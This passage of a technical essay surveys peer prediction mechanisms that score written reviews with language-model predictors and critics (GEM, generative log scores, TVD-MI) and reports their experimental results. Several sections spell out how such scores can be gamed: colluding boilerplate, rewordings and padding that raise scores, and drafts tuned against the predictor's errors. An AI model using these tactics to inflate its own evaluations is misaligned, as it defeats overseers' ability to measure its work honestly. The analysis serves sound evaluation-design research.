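where *y* is the peer's report on this essay and *y*′ a report on another. This grows with *r*, so she should report 100. Cosine similarity prevents the runaway by ignoring the lengths of vectors, but their directions can still be wrong, as with the drugs.

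Radanovic and Faltings (2014), in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, elicit honest numerical reports by asking each agent for her own observation and a forecast of her peer's. A proper scoring rule determines the payment for the forecast. The agent also loses 1 if her reported observation is close to her peer's but their forecasts are far apart. The payer draws a width δ at random between 0 and 1, and the observations count as close if the peer's number lies in an interval of that width centred on hers. The forecasts count as far apart if the divergence between them exceeds δ times a constant Θ. Honest agents never pay the penalty, because people who observe similar things make similar forecasts. An agent who misstates her observation risks reporting a number close to that of a peer whose forecast differs from hers. Because the interval can be very narrow,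 even a small lie carries some risk.

The proof requires a common prior under which forecasts change smoothly with observations, so that some finite Θ is large enough. If observations are Gaussian, a lower bound on their noise is enough to set Θ, although a needlessly large value weakens the penalty. The common prior is harder to drop. Radanovic and Faltings prove that if agents may have Gaussian priors with different means, no mechanism that uses these two reports can make honesty strictly best, because a high observation and a low prior can produce the same forecast as a low observation and a high prior.

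*Peer Neighborhood Mechanisms* (Richardson and Faltings, 2023) needs no forecast and allows signals with many dimensions. It divides the space of reports into boxes, shifts the grid by a random amount, and counts two reports as matching if they fall in the same box. A match pays more if the box was unlikely under a prior that the payer has announced. The random shift makes every misreport lose some matches, whereas with a fixed grid an agent could report any point in the right box and earn the same. Agents must start from the announced prior. Averaged over grid positions, an observation must also raise the probability of the box containing it by a larger factor than that of the box containing any other point. Smaller boxes make matches rarer and better paid, so payments vary more but have the same average.

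This method works poorly with text embeddings because they have many coordinates. BERT's vectors commonly have 768, so if two nearly identical texts had a 1 per cent chance of being split on each coordinate, they would share a box about once in 2,250 draws. Both methods also rely on nearby signals leading to similar beliefs about the peer. But "safe" and "not safe" can have nearby vectors and lead to quite different beliefs, while two paraphrases that lead to the same belief may lie further apart.

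### Treating groups of answers as labels

A payer can avoid measuring distances between answers by grouping those with the same meaning and treating each group as a label. Any mechanism designed for a short list of labels then applies. *Semantic entropy*, a method that Sebastian Farquhar, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal helped develop to detect when a language model is making things up, includes a way to form the groups. The model answers one question several times, and a second model checks whether each answer entails the others, meaning that anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. This entailment test should separate "safe" from "not safe" and put paraphrases together. The more evenly the answers spread over the groups, the less certain the model is.

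However, these groups belong to a single question. "Paris" is common in answers about the capital of France and rare elsewhere, so the payer can't use other tasks to learn how often "Paris" goes with "Lyon". Subtracting the agreement between unrelated answers then barely changes the score, which brings back the problems of plain agreement. Long answers also rarely entail each other in both directions, because each usually contains something the other leaves out, so nearly every review would have a group to itself.

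In an appendix, Lu and colleagues try a variant that avoids both difficulties by grouping individual judgments from all the reviews. They use a language model to split each review into short judgments. They then train an embedding model on these judgments and sort the vectors into 30 clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that keeps the squared distances between points and their cluster's centre small. Each review becomes a list of 30 yes-or-no entries, one for each cluster, that record whether the review contains a judgment from that cluster. The payer then counts how often each pair of entries occurs in two reviews of the same item. An agent's score is the log probability of her peer's entries given her own, summed over the clusters.

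This requires 120 frequencies, four for each cluster, while the full table for two such lists would have 2⁶⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁸. The reduction depends on assuming that the clusters capture everything in a review and are independent of each other, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge are strong assumptions. The clusters may not be independent, because a reviewer who finds the experiments weak may complain about both the small datasets and the missing baselines. If these complaints fall into different clusters, a peer with the same overall opinion gets credit for it twice.

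Lu and colleagues tested the variant on their restaurant reviews and on 911 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They replaced reviews with reviews of other items, or deleted every other judgment, and measured how far the scores fell. The table shows the average fall divided by its standard deviation. For comparison, it also includes their main method, in which a language model predicts the peer's review directly.

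| Data and change | Clusters | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Conference reviews, replaced | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Conference reviews, half the judgments deleted | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Restaurant reviews, replaced | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Restaurant reviews, half the judgments deleted | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the other methods outperform clustering, which they suggest loses too much information. The conference review results fit that conclusion, but on restaurant reviews clustering did about as well as direct prediction. Diners probably make the same few points more often than referees do, and there were over 200 times as many restaurant reviews to learn from.

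### Few clusters or many

Merging clusters alters the report, so by the data-processing inequality it can reduce mutual information but never increase it. If every remark about safety goes into one cluster, the report no longer shows whether the verdict was safe or unsafe. Every text in a cluster also earns the same reward, so "The experiments are weak" might earn as much as a page explaining why, and an agent has no reason to write more than it needs to be placed in that cluster.

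Small clusters leave too little data to estimate how often each pair of labels occurs. Suppose two agents label 1,000 tasks at random, using all labels equally often. They share no information, but a payer who estimates mutual information from the table of pairs will find about 0.04 nats with 10 labels and about 0.5 with 30. With a separate label for every text, she will find the 6.9 nats calculated earlier, compared with only 0.19 for the honest raters of photographs. Splitting the tasks, as Correlated Agreement does, removes this spurious reward, but many pairs will be missing from the half used for learning, and the payer will have to guess their frequencies. Using the yes-or-no entries of Lu and colleagues reduces the problem but requires assuming independence.

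### Agents near a boundary and clusters that move

Even with unlimited data, the payer can't freely choose what her labels will mean. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies agents who form a detailed impression of an essay, represented by a number, but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose the teacher reserves "high" for the best fifth of essays. A grader whose impression is just above the cutoff expects her peer's to be below it, since most essays are worse. If she is paid simply for agreeing with her peer, she says "low". This raises the cutoff, and graders just above the new one face the same choice. If impressions follow a bell curve, the cutoff keeps rising until everyone always says "low".

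Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment stops this drift, but in the bell-curve model the threshold settles in the middle, so half the essays receive "high" whatever the teacher announced. Frongillo and colleagues propose collecting more labels than the payer needs, such as low, medium and high, scoring them with Correlated Agreement, then merging them. In their model, this gives the payer a larger choice of stable thresholds.

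A writer whose honest text lies near the edge of a cluster is in a similar position, since a slight rewording can move it into the next one. She may gain from this despite the data-processing inequality, which only prevents her label from carrying more information about her peer's report than her whole signal does. The label of her honest text has lost some of that information, and another label may predict her peer's report better.

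If the payer forms the clusters from the submitted texts, agents can also change the clusters themselves. For example, suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with 50 texts saying "not safe" at 0 and 50 saying "safe" at 1. With two clusters, k-means separates the two groups. If someone then submits an odd text at 10, giving it its own cluster and merging the other 100 texts produces a total squared distance of 25, while keeping "safe" and "not safe" apart produces at least 79. The best clustering therefore merges the two verdicts, and careful reviewers earn almost nothing for telling safe drugs from unsafe ones. A lazy reviewer would benefit from this if her pay depended on her rank. The payer can prevent it by forming the clusters from older texts, but then a report of a new kind of fault will be assigned to the nearest old cluster.

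## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another answer

With similarity scores, a reviewer in the drug example earned the most by leaving out her verdict. With the log score of Miller and colleagues, she earns the most by giving her true verdict, provided the payer can turn each report into the right forecast of a peer's report. Suppose a peer calls the drug safe with probability 0.85 after a report of "safe", 0.6 after "not safe" and 0.8 after a report with no verdict. A reviewer who thinks the drug is unsafe then expects a score of −0.67 for saying so, −0.78 for leaving the verdict out and −0.86 for calling the drug safe. A reviewer who thinks it is safe also earns the most by saying so. But a payer who collects texts needs a forecast for every text an agent might write, and she can't get these forecasts by counting.

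Lu and colleagues get the forecasts from a language model. Because the model has learned to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, it can estimate how likely one text is to follow another, even when both are new. The payer needs no other tasks to learn from, and agents don't have to supply forecasts. A written review also gives the model much more information than a label does, so texts may be easier to elicit than labels, which Lu and colleagues find somewhat paradoxical.

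Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism puts the agent's review in a prompt, tells the model that it is the second reviewer of the same paper, and asks for its own judgments. The model doesn't get to write them. The payer feeds it the peer's actual review one token at a time and records the probability that it gave each token before seeing it. The agent's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

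*S*(*r*, *y*) = ln Q(*y* | *r*) = Σ ln Q(*y*ₖ | *r*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁),

where *r* is the report, *y* is the peer answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and Q stands for the predictor's probabilities. Multiplying the token probabilities would give the probability of the whole peer answer, so adding their logarithms gives its log score. At no point does the model judge whether the agent's review is correct.

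### A four-word review

Suppose the peer's review of a restaurant is "The soup was cold". The table gives made-up probabilities for each token under three prompts. The end of the text counts as a token too.

| Token | No report | Report: "My soup arrived lukewarm" | Report: "The soup was delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| soup | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| was | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
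| cold | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| end of text | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sum of logarithms | −9.32 | −4.93 | −8.62 |

The diner with the lukewarm soup scores 3.69 more than the one who enjoyed it, entirely because of the word "cold". Both gain 2.30 for making "soup" less surprising, so even the diner who contradicts her peer scores higher than someone who submits nothing. Lu and colleagues expect the same effect in reviews of papers. A review that reveals only the paper's topic, a new learning algorithm, makes "loss function" and "training" more likely in the next review.

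### Subtracting what the predictor expected anyway

These scores are hard to compare across tasks, because a long peer answer has a low probability whatever the agent wrote. GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore subtracts the log probability that the predictor gives the peer answer without a report:

GEM(*r*, *y*) = ln Q(*y* | *r*) − ln Q(*y*).

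This is the predictor's estimate of the *pointwise mutual information* of the two answers. If the probabilities are exact, its average over tasks is the mutual information. In the soup example, the two reports now score 4.38 and 0.69.

The subtraction leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. The payer computes ln Q(*y*) without using the agent's report, so it shifts the score of every report she might submit by the same amount, and the two diners' scores still differ by 3.69.

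Dividing the score by the length of the peer answer would also make tasks easier to compare, but it would give agents an incentive to overstate the probability of short answers. Suppose an agent expects her peer to write either one token or four, with equal probability. With the score divided by length, her true 50–50 forecast scores −0.43 on average, while a forecast of 80 per cent for the short answer scores −0.31.

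Subtraction does not stop two agents from gaming the score together. Suppose they agree to submit the same 50 tokens of boilerplate for every restaurant. A predictor might give each token a probability of 0.2 before reading the other agent's report and 0.9 after. The GEM score is then 50 × ln(0.9/0.2), or about 75 nats. The true mutual information is zero, because the boilerplate never varies and an ideal predictor would expect it without reading a report. The original method of Miller and colleagues has the same weakness when two raters always say yes.

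Qiu and colleagues also set the reward to the difference between two log probabilities, but their predictor's prompt includes randomly chosen past questions with both agents' answers. If the same boilerplate appears in several of those answers, the predictor should already assign it a high probability, which would shrink the reward for repeating it.

### Why an accurate predictor makes honesty pay

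Lu and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the predictor is accurate enough. The proof uses two quantities. The *conditional entropy* H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the peer answer Y that remains for someone who knows the agent's signal X. It is the average of −ln P(*y* | *x*), where P is the true probability, and for the two raters of photographs it is 0.50. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

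D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*y*) ln [ P(*y*) / Q(*y*) ].

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) measures how much log score a forecaster loses on average by announcing Q when the true distribution is P. It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, which is what it means for the log score to be strictly proper.

The main assumption is that, for every signal *x*, the predictor's forecast after reading *x* has a KL divergence of at most epsilon from the true distribution of the peer answer. The agents must also know this. Suppose the peer is honest and careful, and the agent has signal *x* but submits some text *r*. Her expected score is

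Σ P(*y* | *x*) ln Q(*y* | *r*) = −H(Y | X = *x*) − D( P(· | *x*) ‖ Q(· | *r*) ).

Her signal fixes the first term, so her report affects only the second, which is the distance between what she believes about her peer and what the predictor infers from her text.

If she is honest, *r* is *x* and the divergence is at most ε, so her score averaged over signals is at least −H(Y | X) − ε. If she submits anything else, the divergence can't be negative, so her average score is at most −H(Y | X). Altering her answer therefore can't raise her average score by more than ε. With a perfect predictor, ε is zero, and stochastic relevance makes honesty strictly better than submitting what an agent with a different signal would have written.

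The same reasoning covers effort. Someone who skims the paper knows only *f*(X), the low-effort part of the signal, and can't expect more than −H(Y | *f*(X)). Careful, honest work beats skimming by at least

I(X; Y | *f*(X)) − ε,

the information that careful reading adds, less the predictor's error. It beats doing nothing by at least I(X; Y) − ε. (The published proof prints one inequality between entropies the wrong way round, but the result stands.)

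The payer can multiply the scores to cover the cost of careful reading, but this also multiplies any error in the predictor. If careful reading costs a reviewer 10 dollars more than skimming and raises the score by 5 nats, the payer must offer at least 2 dollars per nat. At that rate, a reviewer might gain up to 2 dollars from each nat of error.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for payment by true mutual information, under which an agent cannot gain by misreporting, no matter what the other agents do. Here the forecasts are suited to honest peers, so if the peer lies, the agent may do better by adjusting her own report to the lie.

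### Accuracy on honest reports is enough

The proof assumes nothing about what the predictor outputs when given a dishonest text. An agent can submit flattery, gibberish or a plea for a high score, and the resulting forecast may be absurd, but no forecast can give her a higher score than the true one would.

Most estimates of mutual information lack this protection. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues give a guarantee for the family of scores based on mutual information that requires the estimate to be within epsilon of the truth for every manipulation an agent might use. Even then, an agent can gain up to twice epsilon by manipulating. They call the condition strong because manipulated texts may be unlike anything the scoring model has handled before.

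The weaker condition suffices for the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism because its probabilities are normalised, meaning that after any report they add up to no more than 1 over all possible peer answers. If the payer instead asked a chatbot to rate how likely each verdict is, from 0 to 1, a persuasive report might lead it to answer 0.9 for both "safe" and "not safe". The agent would then earn ln 0.9 = −0.11 whatever her peer wrote, far more than the −0.67 for an honest report that the drug is unsafe. A language model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so their products are normalised too, as long as the payer includes the probability that the text ends where it does. Otherwise "good" and "good food" could both have a probability close to 1, because "good food" begins with "good".

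Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for GEM, but about models instead of incentives. If model H's answers are more informative than model L's in Blackwell's sense, then H's average score is at least L's minus epsilon. However, they state the accuracy condition as a bound on D(Q ‖ P), while their proof requires a bound on D(P ‖ Q). The two can differ greatly. If the predictor assigns zero probability to an answer that 1 per cent of peers write, D(Q ‖ P) can be as low as 0.01, but D(P ‖ Q) is infinite, and so is the loss whenever a peer writes that answer.

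### Writing for the predictor

An agent can still gain up to epsilon under this guarantee by altering an honest report. This is possible whenever a different text leads the predictor to a better forecast than the honest report does.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a drug is safe and expects her peer to call it safe with probability 0.85. If she writes "The drug appears safe" and the predictor underestimates that probability as 0.75, her expected score is −0.452. If she writes "The drug is completely safe" and the predictor's estimate rises to 0.85, her expected score is −0.423. Overstating her opinion gains her 0.03 nats, which is all that the predictor's error had taken from her expected score. If she leaves out the verdict, the predictor uses its usual estimate of 0.80 and her expected score is −0.431, which is also higher than for the honest answer. If the predictor overestimated the probability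 instead, she would gain by hedging.

These errors add up over a long answer, because the KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token. An excess of 0.1 nats per token means the predictor gives the actual tokens, on a geometric average, about 10 per cent less probability than an ideal forecaster would. Over 200 tokens the excess is 20 nats, about as much as an agent lost in Lu and colleagues' experiments by submitting a review of the wrong paper. With an epsilon of 20, the theorem can't guarantee that honesty beats even quite serious misreporting.

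This is the worst case, and actual gains should be smaller because some of the predictor's errors are the same whatever the agent reports. If the predictor underestimates how often reviewers complain about typos, for example, she can't do much about it unless her own report mentions typos. But recovering just 5 of the 20 nats would offset the loss from deleting every other sentence of a conference review. She also doesn't need to understand the predictor's errors if she can run the same model, because she can then search among drafts for one that scores well, just as she could with a similarity score.

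The payer can't measure epsilon because she sees only honest agents' average score, which is −H(Y | X) minus the predictor's average error. If honest agents average −300 with one predictor and −280 with another, the first predictor's error must be at least 20 nats, but the second's is still unknown. She can reduce the error by training the predictor on past pairs of reviews, since this directly raises the average score. Lu and colleagues suggest such training but use models without it. Before scoring, they also have GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 rewrite both reviews as short judgments in uniform wording, and any useful detail this removes from the agent's review adds to the error.

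### Reviews with parts missing

Lu and colleagues compared this mechanism, which they call direct prediction, with clustering. They used reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2020 and 1,000 restaurants on Yelp. In each test, they drew two reviews of the same item, scored the first against the second, then damaged the first and scored it again. They ran 500 tests on the papers and 1,000 on the restaurants. The predictor was Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

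As in the comparison with clustering, they replaced reviews and deleted judgments. They also deleted every other sentence. The last column below estimates how often a damaged review scored lower than the original. The estimate assumes that the changes in score follow a bell curve, which was roughly true.

| Data and change | Average fall (nats) | Standard deviation | Share of scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
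| Papers, review replaced | 20.8 | 20.5 | 84% |
| Papers, half the sentences deleted | 5.1 | 15.3 | 63% |
| Papers, half the judgments deleted | 8.9 | 10.5 | 80% |
| Restaurants, review replaced | 5.0 | 10.9 | 68% |
| Restaurants, half the sentences deleted | 0.5 | 7.3 | 53% |
| Restaurants, half the judgments deleted | 0.4 | 5.6 | 53% |

All six average falls are statistically significant. Incentives depend on the average score, at least for risk-neutral agents. But a single score is weak evidence of a restaurant review's quality, since deleting half of a review raised its score nearly as often as it lowered it. A payer would need to average about 870 such comparisons before the expected fall reached twice its standard error. Lu and colleagues suggest that restaurant reviews are harder to predict because they are shorter, more varied and less standardised.

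The text is still more useful than the numerical ratings. As a baseline, Lu and colleagues applied the original method of Miller and colleagues to the ratings alone, using past ratings to learn which ones tend to occur together. Replacing a conference review lowered the ratings-based score by 0.34 standard deviations and the text-based score by 1.01. For restaurant reviews, the drops were 0.09 for ratings and 0.46 for text.

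These tests show that the score responds to missing information, but not that honesty is the best strategy, because nobody searched for texts that would score higher than the originals. Lu and colleagues describe the tests as a sanity check and leave more sophisticated manipulation for later work.

### GEM and its dependence on the models behind it

To compute GEM, Xu and colleagues run a similar prompt twice, once with the agent's review and once with the words "Not Available" in its place. The predictor in their main tests is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o does the rewriting.

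Xu and colleagues compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings were identical, was 0.43, compared with 0.02 for BLEU and −0.06 for BERTScore. Simply asking GPT-4o to judge each review's quality gave a higher correlation of 0.54.

They then altered reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2023. The table gives the change in GEM, measured in standard deviations of the scores, first with GPT-4o as the rewriting model and then with a version of Llama 3.2.

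| Change to the review | GPT-4o rewrites | Llama rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.40 | −0.57 |
| The same, with GPT-4o filling the gaps | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| Replaced by a review based on the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Meaningless sentences added | −0.06 | +0.14 |

When GPT-4o rewrites the answers, GEM falls whenever information is lost and never rises when a change adds no information. When Llama rewrites them, rewording and padding both raise the score, and the correlation with the instructor's grades drops to 0.27. Since the predictor stayed the same, these increases must come from the rewriting. If the rewriting model leaves differences in wording, they reach the predictor and an agent can exploit them.

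Better rewriting may not be enough to prevent this. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues used the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 for the rewriting and tested GEM on reviews from ICLR 2026. Rewording now raised the score by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. They suspect the difference comes from their stronger manipulation, which let the rewording model reorganise a review as well as polish its language. The gain is small, but the rewording wasn't optimised for the predictor. An agent who selected among many rewordings could presumably gain more.

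Across seven collections of texts, GEM did not fall significantly in 5 of the 37 tests that removed information, and it rose significantly in 7 of the 30 manipulation tests. Five of those seven rises were on the ICLR 2026 reviews. GEM's correlation with human ratings was 0.46 and 0.48 on two sets of student reviews, but only 0.14 on summaries and 0.11 on answers to medical questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that scores of this kind do worse on these last two tasks because the standard for a good answer can be more complex or subjective.

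Choosing another predictor changes the scores far more than it changes their order. Xu and colleagues used GEM to compare 20 language models as reviewers. GPT-4o's reviews averaged 48 nats of information about the human reviews with the 8-billion-parameter predictor, but only 20 with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Mutual information doesn't depend on which model estimates it, so at least one of these figures must be wrong by 14 nats or more. The two predictors still ranked the 20 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. GEM is therefore better suited to comparing reviewers than to measuring how much information each provides. A payer who converts nats into dollars would have to reset the rate for every new predictor.

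Xu and colleagues also checked whether the estimates are mutually consistent. For the true probabilities of two reviews *x* and *y*, P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) equals P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*). Over 5,328 ordered pairs of conference reviews, the predictor's estimates of these two products had a rank correlation of 0.94, although they were not equal. This is a weak test, because two long reviews have a low joint probability in either order. The products could rank the pairs almost identically even if *x* seemed far more informative about *y* than *y* about *x*.

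### Models that reveal their probabilities

All of these scores require the predictor's probability for each token of a text that somebody else wrote. GPT-4 didn't provide these probabilities when Lu and colleagues ran their experiments, so they used it for rewriting and used Llama 2 for the forecasts. In 2026, Xu and colleagues noted that some commercial services still didn't provide them. A payer may therefore have to use a weaker model that she can run herself, with a larger epsilon.

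If she chooses an openly available model, the agents can run it too and easily test drafts against it. She could keep her prompt secret or train a private version, but Lu and colleagues assume that the agents know the predictor is accurate, and the agents would then have to take her word for it. Lu and colleagues also offer a version of the method that doesn't use token probabilities, in which a chatbot rates how strongly the report supports each judgment in the peer answer.

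## Asking a language model whether two answers share a task

A payer who can't get token probabilities can instead show a language model two answers, without their tasks, and ask whether both respond to the same task. A model used this way is called a *critic*. The payer shows it both *matched* pairs, in which two agents answered the same task, and *unrelated* pairs, in which the answers belong to different tasks. An agent's score is the share of her matched pairs that the critic labels "same", minus the share of her unrelated pairs that it labels "same".

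Suppose an agent has reviewed 100 papers. The critic compares each of her reviews once with a peer's review of the same paper and once with a peer's review of another paper. If it calls 80 of the matched pairs and 30 of the unrelated pairs "same", she scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Another agent submits "A promising paper, but the experiments could be stronger" every time. That sentence fits almost any paper, so the critic might call 60 pairs of each kind "same", which gives a score of 0. Robertson and Koyejo (2025) introduced this score for texts in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* and called it TVD-MI, for total variation distance mutual information.

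### Why the difference between the rates measures information

Shannon's mutual information belongs to a family. For any convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0, the *f-mutual information* of two answers is

I_f(X; Y) = Σ P(*x*) P(*y*) *f*(*r*(*x*, *y*)), where *r*(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*)).

The ratio *r* compares how often two answers occur together on a shared task with how often they would on unrelated tasks. Choosing *f*(*r*) = *r* ln *r* gives Shannon mutual information, and *f*(*r*) = ½|*r* − 1| gives *total variation*, which ranges from 0 to 1. Every measure in this family satisfies the data-processing inequality.

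These formulas need probabilities that nobody has for texts. The *variational form* replaces them with a search for a good scoring function T:

I_f(X; Y) = max over T of { average of T over matched pairs − average of *f*\*(T) over unrelated pairs }.

Here *f*\*(*b*), the conjugate of *f*, is the largest value of *ab* − *f*(*a*) over all *a* ≥ 0. The formula follows from the fact that a convex curve never dips below its tangent lines. The line with slope *b* that touches the curve from below is *ab* − *f*\*(*b*), so

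*f*(*a*) ≥ *ab* − *f*\*(*b*).

If we set *a* to the ratio *r*(*x*, *y*) and *b* to T(*x*, *y*), multiply both sides by P(*x*)P(*y*), and sum over all pairs, the left side becomes the f-mutual information. On the right, P(*x*)P(*y*) times the ratio is P(*x*, *y*), so the first term becomes the average of T over matched pairs and the second becomes the average of *f*\*(T) over unrelated pairs. Any T therefore gives a lower bound, which is exact when T is the slope of *f* at the true ratio.

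For total variation, the curve ½|*r* − 1| is a V with slope −½ to the left of 1 and ½ to the right. The best T therefore takes only two values, which a critic can supply with a yes or no answer. The answer depends on whether a pair is more likely on a shared task than on unrelated tasks, but not on how much more likely. Between −½ and ½, *f*\*(*b*) is *b*, so the bound is the rate of yes answers on matched pairs minus the rate on unrelated pairs.

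For the two raters of photographs, the best critic answers yes when the labels match. It answers yes on 80 per cent of matched pairs and 50 per cent of unrelated ones, so it gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which equals Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. A critic that answers yes only when both labels are "yes" gets 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, which is still a valid lower bound. With longer lists, the best critic answers yes for exactly the pairs that Correlated Agreement counts as agreement.

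Estimating Shannon information is harder because the critic must supply the ratio itself, since the slope of *r* ln *r* is 1 + ln *r*. For the two raters, the ratios are 1.6 for matching labels and 0.4 for different ones, and the bound is 0.19 nats. If a critic overestimates the first ratio as 3.2, the bound drops to −0.05. The yes-or-no score stays at 0.3 because 3.2 and 1.6 are both above 1. *PromptNCE* (2026) nevertheless tries to get the quantities needed for Shannon information by prompting a language model to state probabilities. It adapts older methods in which a trained critic picks out an answer's true partner from among distractors.

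### Learning the critic from the answers

In 2020, Schoenebeck and Yu turned the variational form into a payment rule. The payment is T for two agents' reports on the same task, minus *f*\*(T) for a pair of reports on different tasks. The payer can derive T from an estimate of the joint distribution or search directly for the function that best separates same-task pairs from different-task pairs.

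In their example of commuting times, two drivers report how long the same route took them each day. Suppose their times follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.8, and measure each time in standard deviations from the average. If the first driver reports an average time, the best yes-or-no critic answers yes when the second reports anything from −0.76 to 0.76. If the first reports 1, the interval runs from 0.18 to 2.32. The payer never has to see the same pair of times twice, because the average, the spread and the correlation determine every interval. (The paper draws the yes region as an ellipse and concludes that a driver with an extreme time could misreport it at no cost. The ellipse results from leaving part of the ratio out of the formula. With the correct intervals, each driver does strictly best by being honest if the other is.)

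Whatever the agents report and whatever T the payer uses, the average payment can't exceed the f-mutual information of the reports, because every T gives a lower bound on it. By the data-processing inequality, the f-mutual information of the reports can't exceed that of the signals, which is what honest reports earn on average under the ideal T. So if honest reports earn within epsilon of that amount under the payer's T, no strategies can earn more than epsilon above honesty, even if the agents coordinate them beforehand and T is badly wrong about dishonest reports. Agents also can't profit by corrupting the reports from which the payer learns T, since no reports earn more under any T than honest reports earn under the ideal one.

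The boilerplate earns two agents nothing under this rule, because it makes matched and unrelated pairs look identical. Under GEM, it could earn them about 75 nats.

The guarantee requires independent tasks drawn from one distribution, and each agent must use only her own signal and apply the same strategy to every task. The payer must learn T on tasks other than those she pays for. She must also know enough about the distribution to restrict her search to a manageable set of functions. The number of tasks she needs then grows with the inverse square of epsilon. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that, for smooth *f*, no estimate from a fixed number of tasks is right on average for every distribution, so this approach can't reduce epsilon to zero in general. With total variation, the guarantee is only informed truthfulness, as with Correlated Agreement, so some other strategies may tie with honesty.

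When most agents are lazy, comparing each worker's report with a random peer's can pay the worker almost nothing, as happens if only two agents do the work and the rest submit noise. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest comparing the report with a prediction built from everyone else's reports instead, which can filter out much of the noise.

A language model can act as critic without learning from the agents' answers, but nobody has proved that it comes within a small epsilon of the best critic. The payer can compare critics, because she assigned the tasks and knows which pairs of answers are matched. On honest answers, the critic with the larger difference between the rates at which it judges matched and unmatched pairs to share a task is closer to the best one.

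### What a sample of pairs can certify

Robertson and Koyejo treat the evaluating model, which they call the overseer, as a strategic player too. An agent's payment is the sum of its estimated information with each of the other agents, and the overseer's payment is the sum of the agents' payments. The estimate has to be a valid lower bound, so the overseer can't raise its payment by announcing any number it likes. Calling every pair "same" produces a bound of zero, and the overseer earns the most by separating matched from unrelated pairs as well as it can. This is only a model of incentives, since in the experiments the researchers prompt the overseer and don't pay or train it.

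Their main theorem limits how much information a payer can *certify*, meaning the largest lower bound she can state with high confidence without knowing anything about the distribution. It extends a result on Shannon information that David McAllester and Karl Stratos published in 2020. The theorem covers estimators that receive *N* pairs of answers and use only the pattern of repeats, without reading the answers. Let δ be the error rate the payer accepts, *k* any positive whole number, and M = 2*kN*². With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/*k*, she can certify no more than

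- ln M nats of Shannon information, or
- 1 − 1/M of total variation.

The proof replaces the rare pairs in the true distribution with a limited number of equally likely ones. If no rare pair appears twice in the sample, the payer can't detect the replacement. The new distribution has only M possible pairs, so it can't contain more information than the amounts above.

With *k* = 20 and 1,000 pairs, the limit for Shannon information is 17.5 nats. Certifying the 48 nats that GEM estimated for GPT-4o's reviews would take more than four billion pairs, because the required number grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.65 per nat. For total variation, the limit at 1,000 pairs is within a few hundred-millionths of the maximum, 1. Robertson and Koyejo describe this as a polynomial guarantee and use it to justify choosing total variation.

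However, a payer may be unable to certify a value close to 1 even when the limit is close to 1. If every text in the sample is unique, an estimator that can't read the texts can't rule out that the agents typed at random, so it can't certify either kind of information. A critic avoids this problem by reading the texts, and its reliability can be estimated by ordinary sampling. With rates of 80 and 30 per cent on 100 independent pairs of each kind, the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.06, and four times as many pairs would halve it. The theorem doesn't undermine payment by log score either, because the proof for Lu and colleagues' mechanism requires accurate forecasts but doesn't require certifying a number of nats.

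### Same task or better answer?

The payer knows whether two answers share a task, so it can check a language model's judgment on that question. Many evaluators instead ask the model which answer is better. Its reply is an opinion, which the payer can't check and an agent can influence with anything that looks like quality. When the model judges whether answers share a task, an agent who sounds impressive in every answer affects matched and unrelated pairs alike, so the subtraction removes much of the benefit.

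Robertson and Koyejo compared the two questions on ten datasets: two of translations, seven of summaries and one of peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers to each task under about 30 different instructions. Some asked for faithful work or a change of style, and others for subtle falsehoods, a slanted selection of facts or minimal effort. The same model then acted as the critic. Its instructions were to look for shared details and themes and to give one of three verdicts instead of two: significant, little or no information gain. The model also acted as a judge, picking the better of two answers with or without the source text.

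On all ten datasets, the critic scored good-faith answers higher on average than problematic ones, by 1.8 standard deviations for peer reviews and up to 7.2 for summaries. Without the source text, the judge rated the problematic answers higher on three datasets. With the source text, the judge separated the two groups better than the critic did on medical abstracts and literary translations, but worse on the other eight datasets. The table gives average scores for several kinds of news summary. The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

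| News summary | Critic | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Written by a person | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Hints of conspiracy added | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Low effort | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Facts altered | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The judge ranked summaries with altered facts far above human-written ones. The critic ranked the altered summaries last, but it barely distinguished the human-written ones from those with invented conspiracies, which presumably still shared many details with other summaries of the same article.

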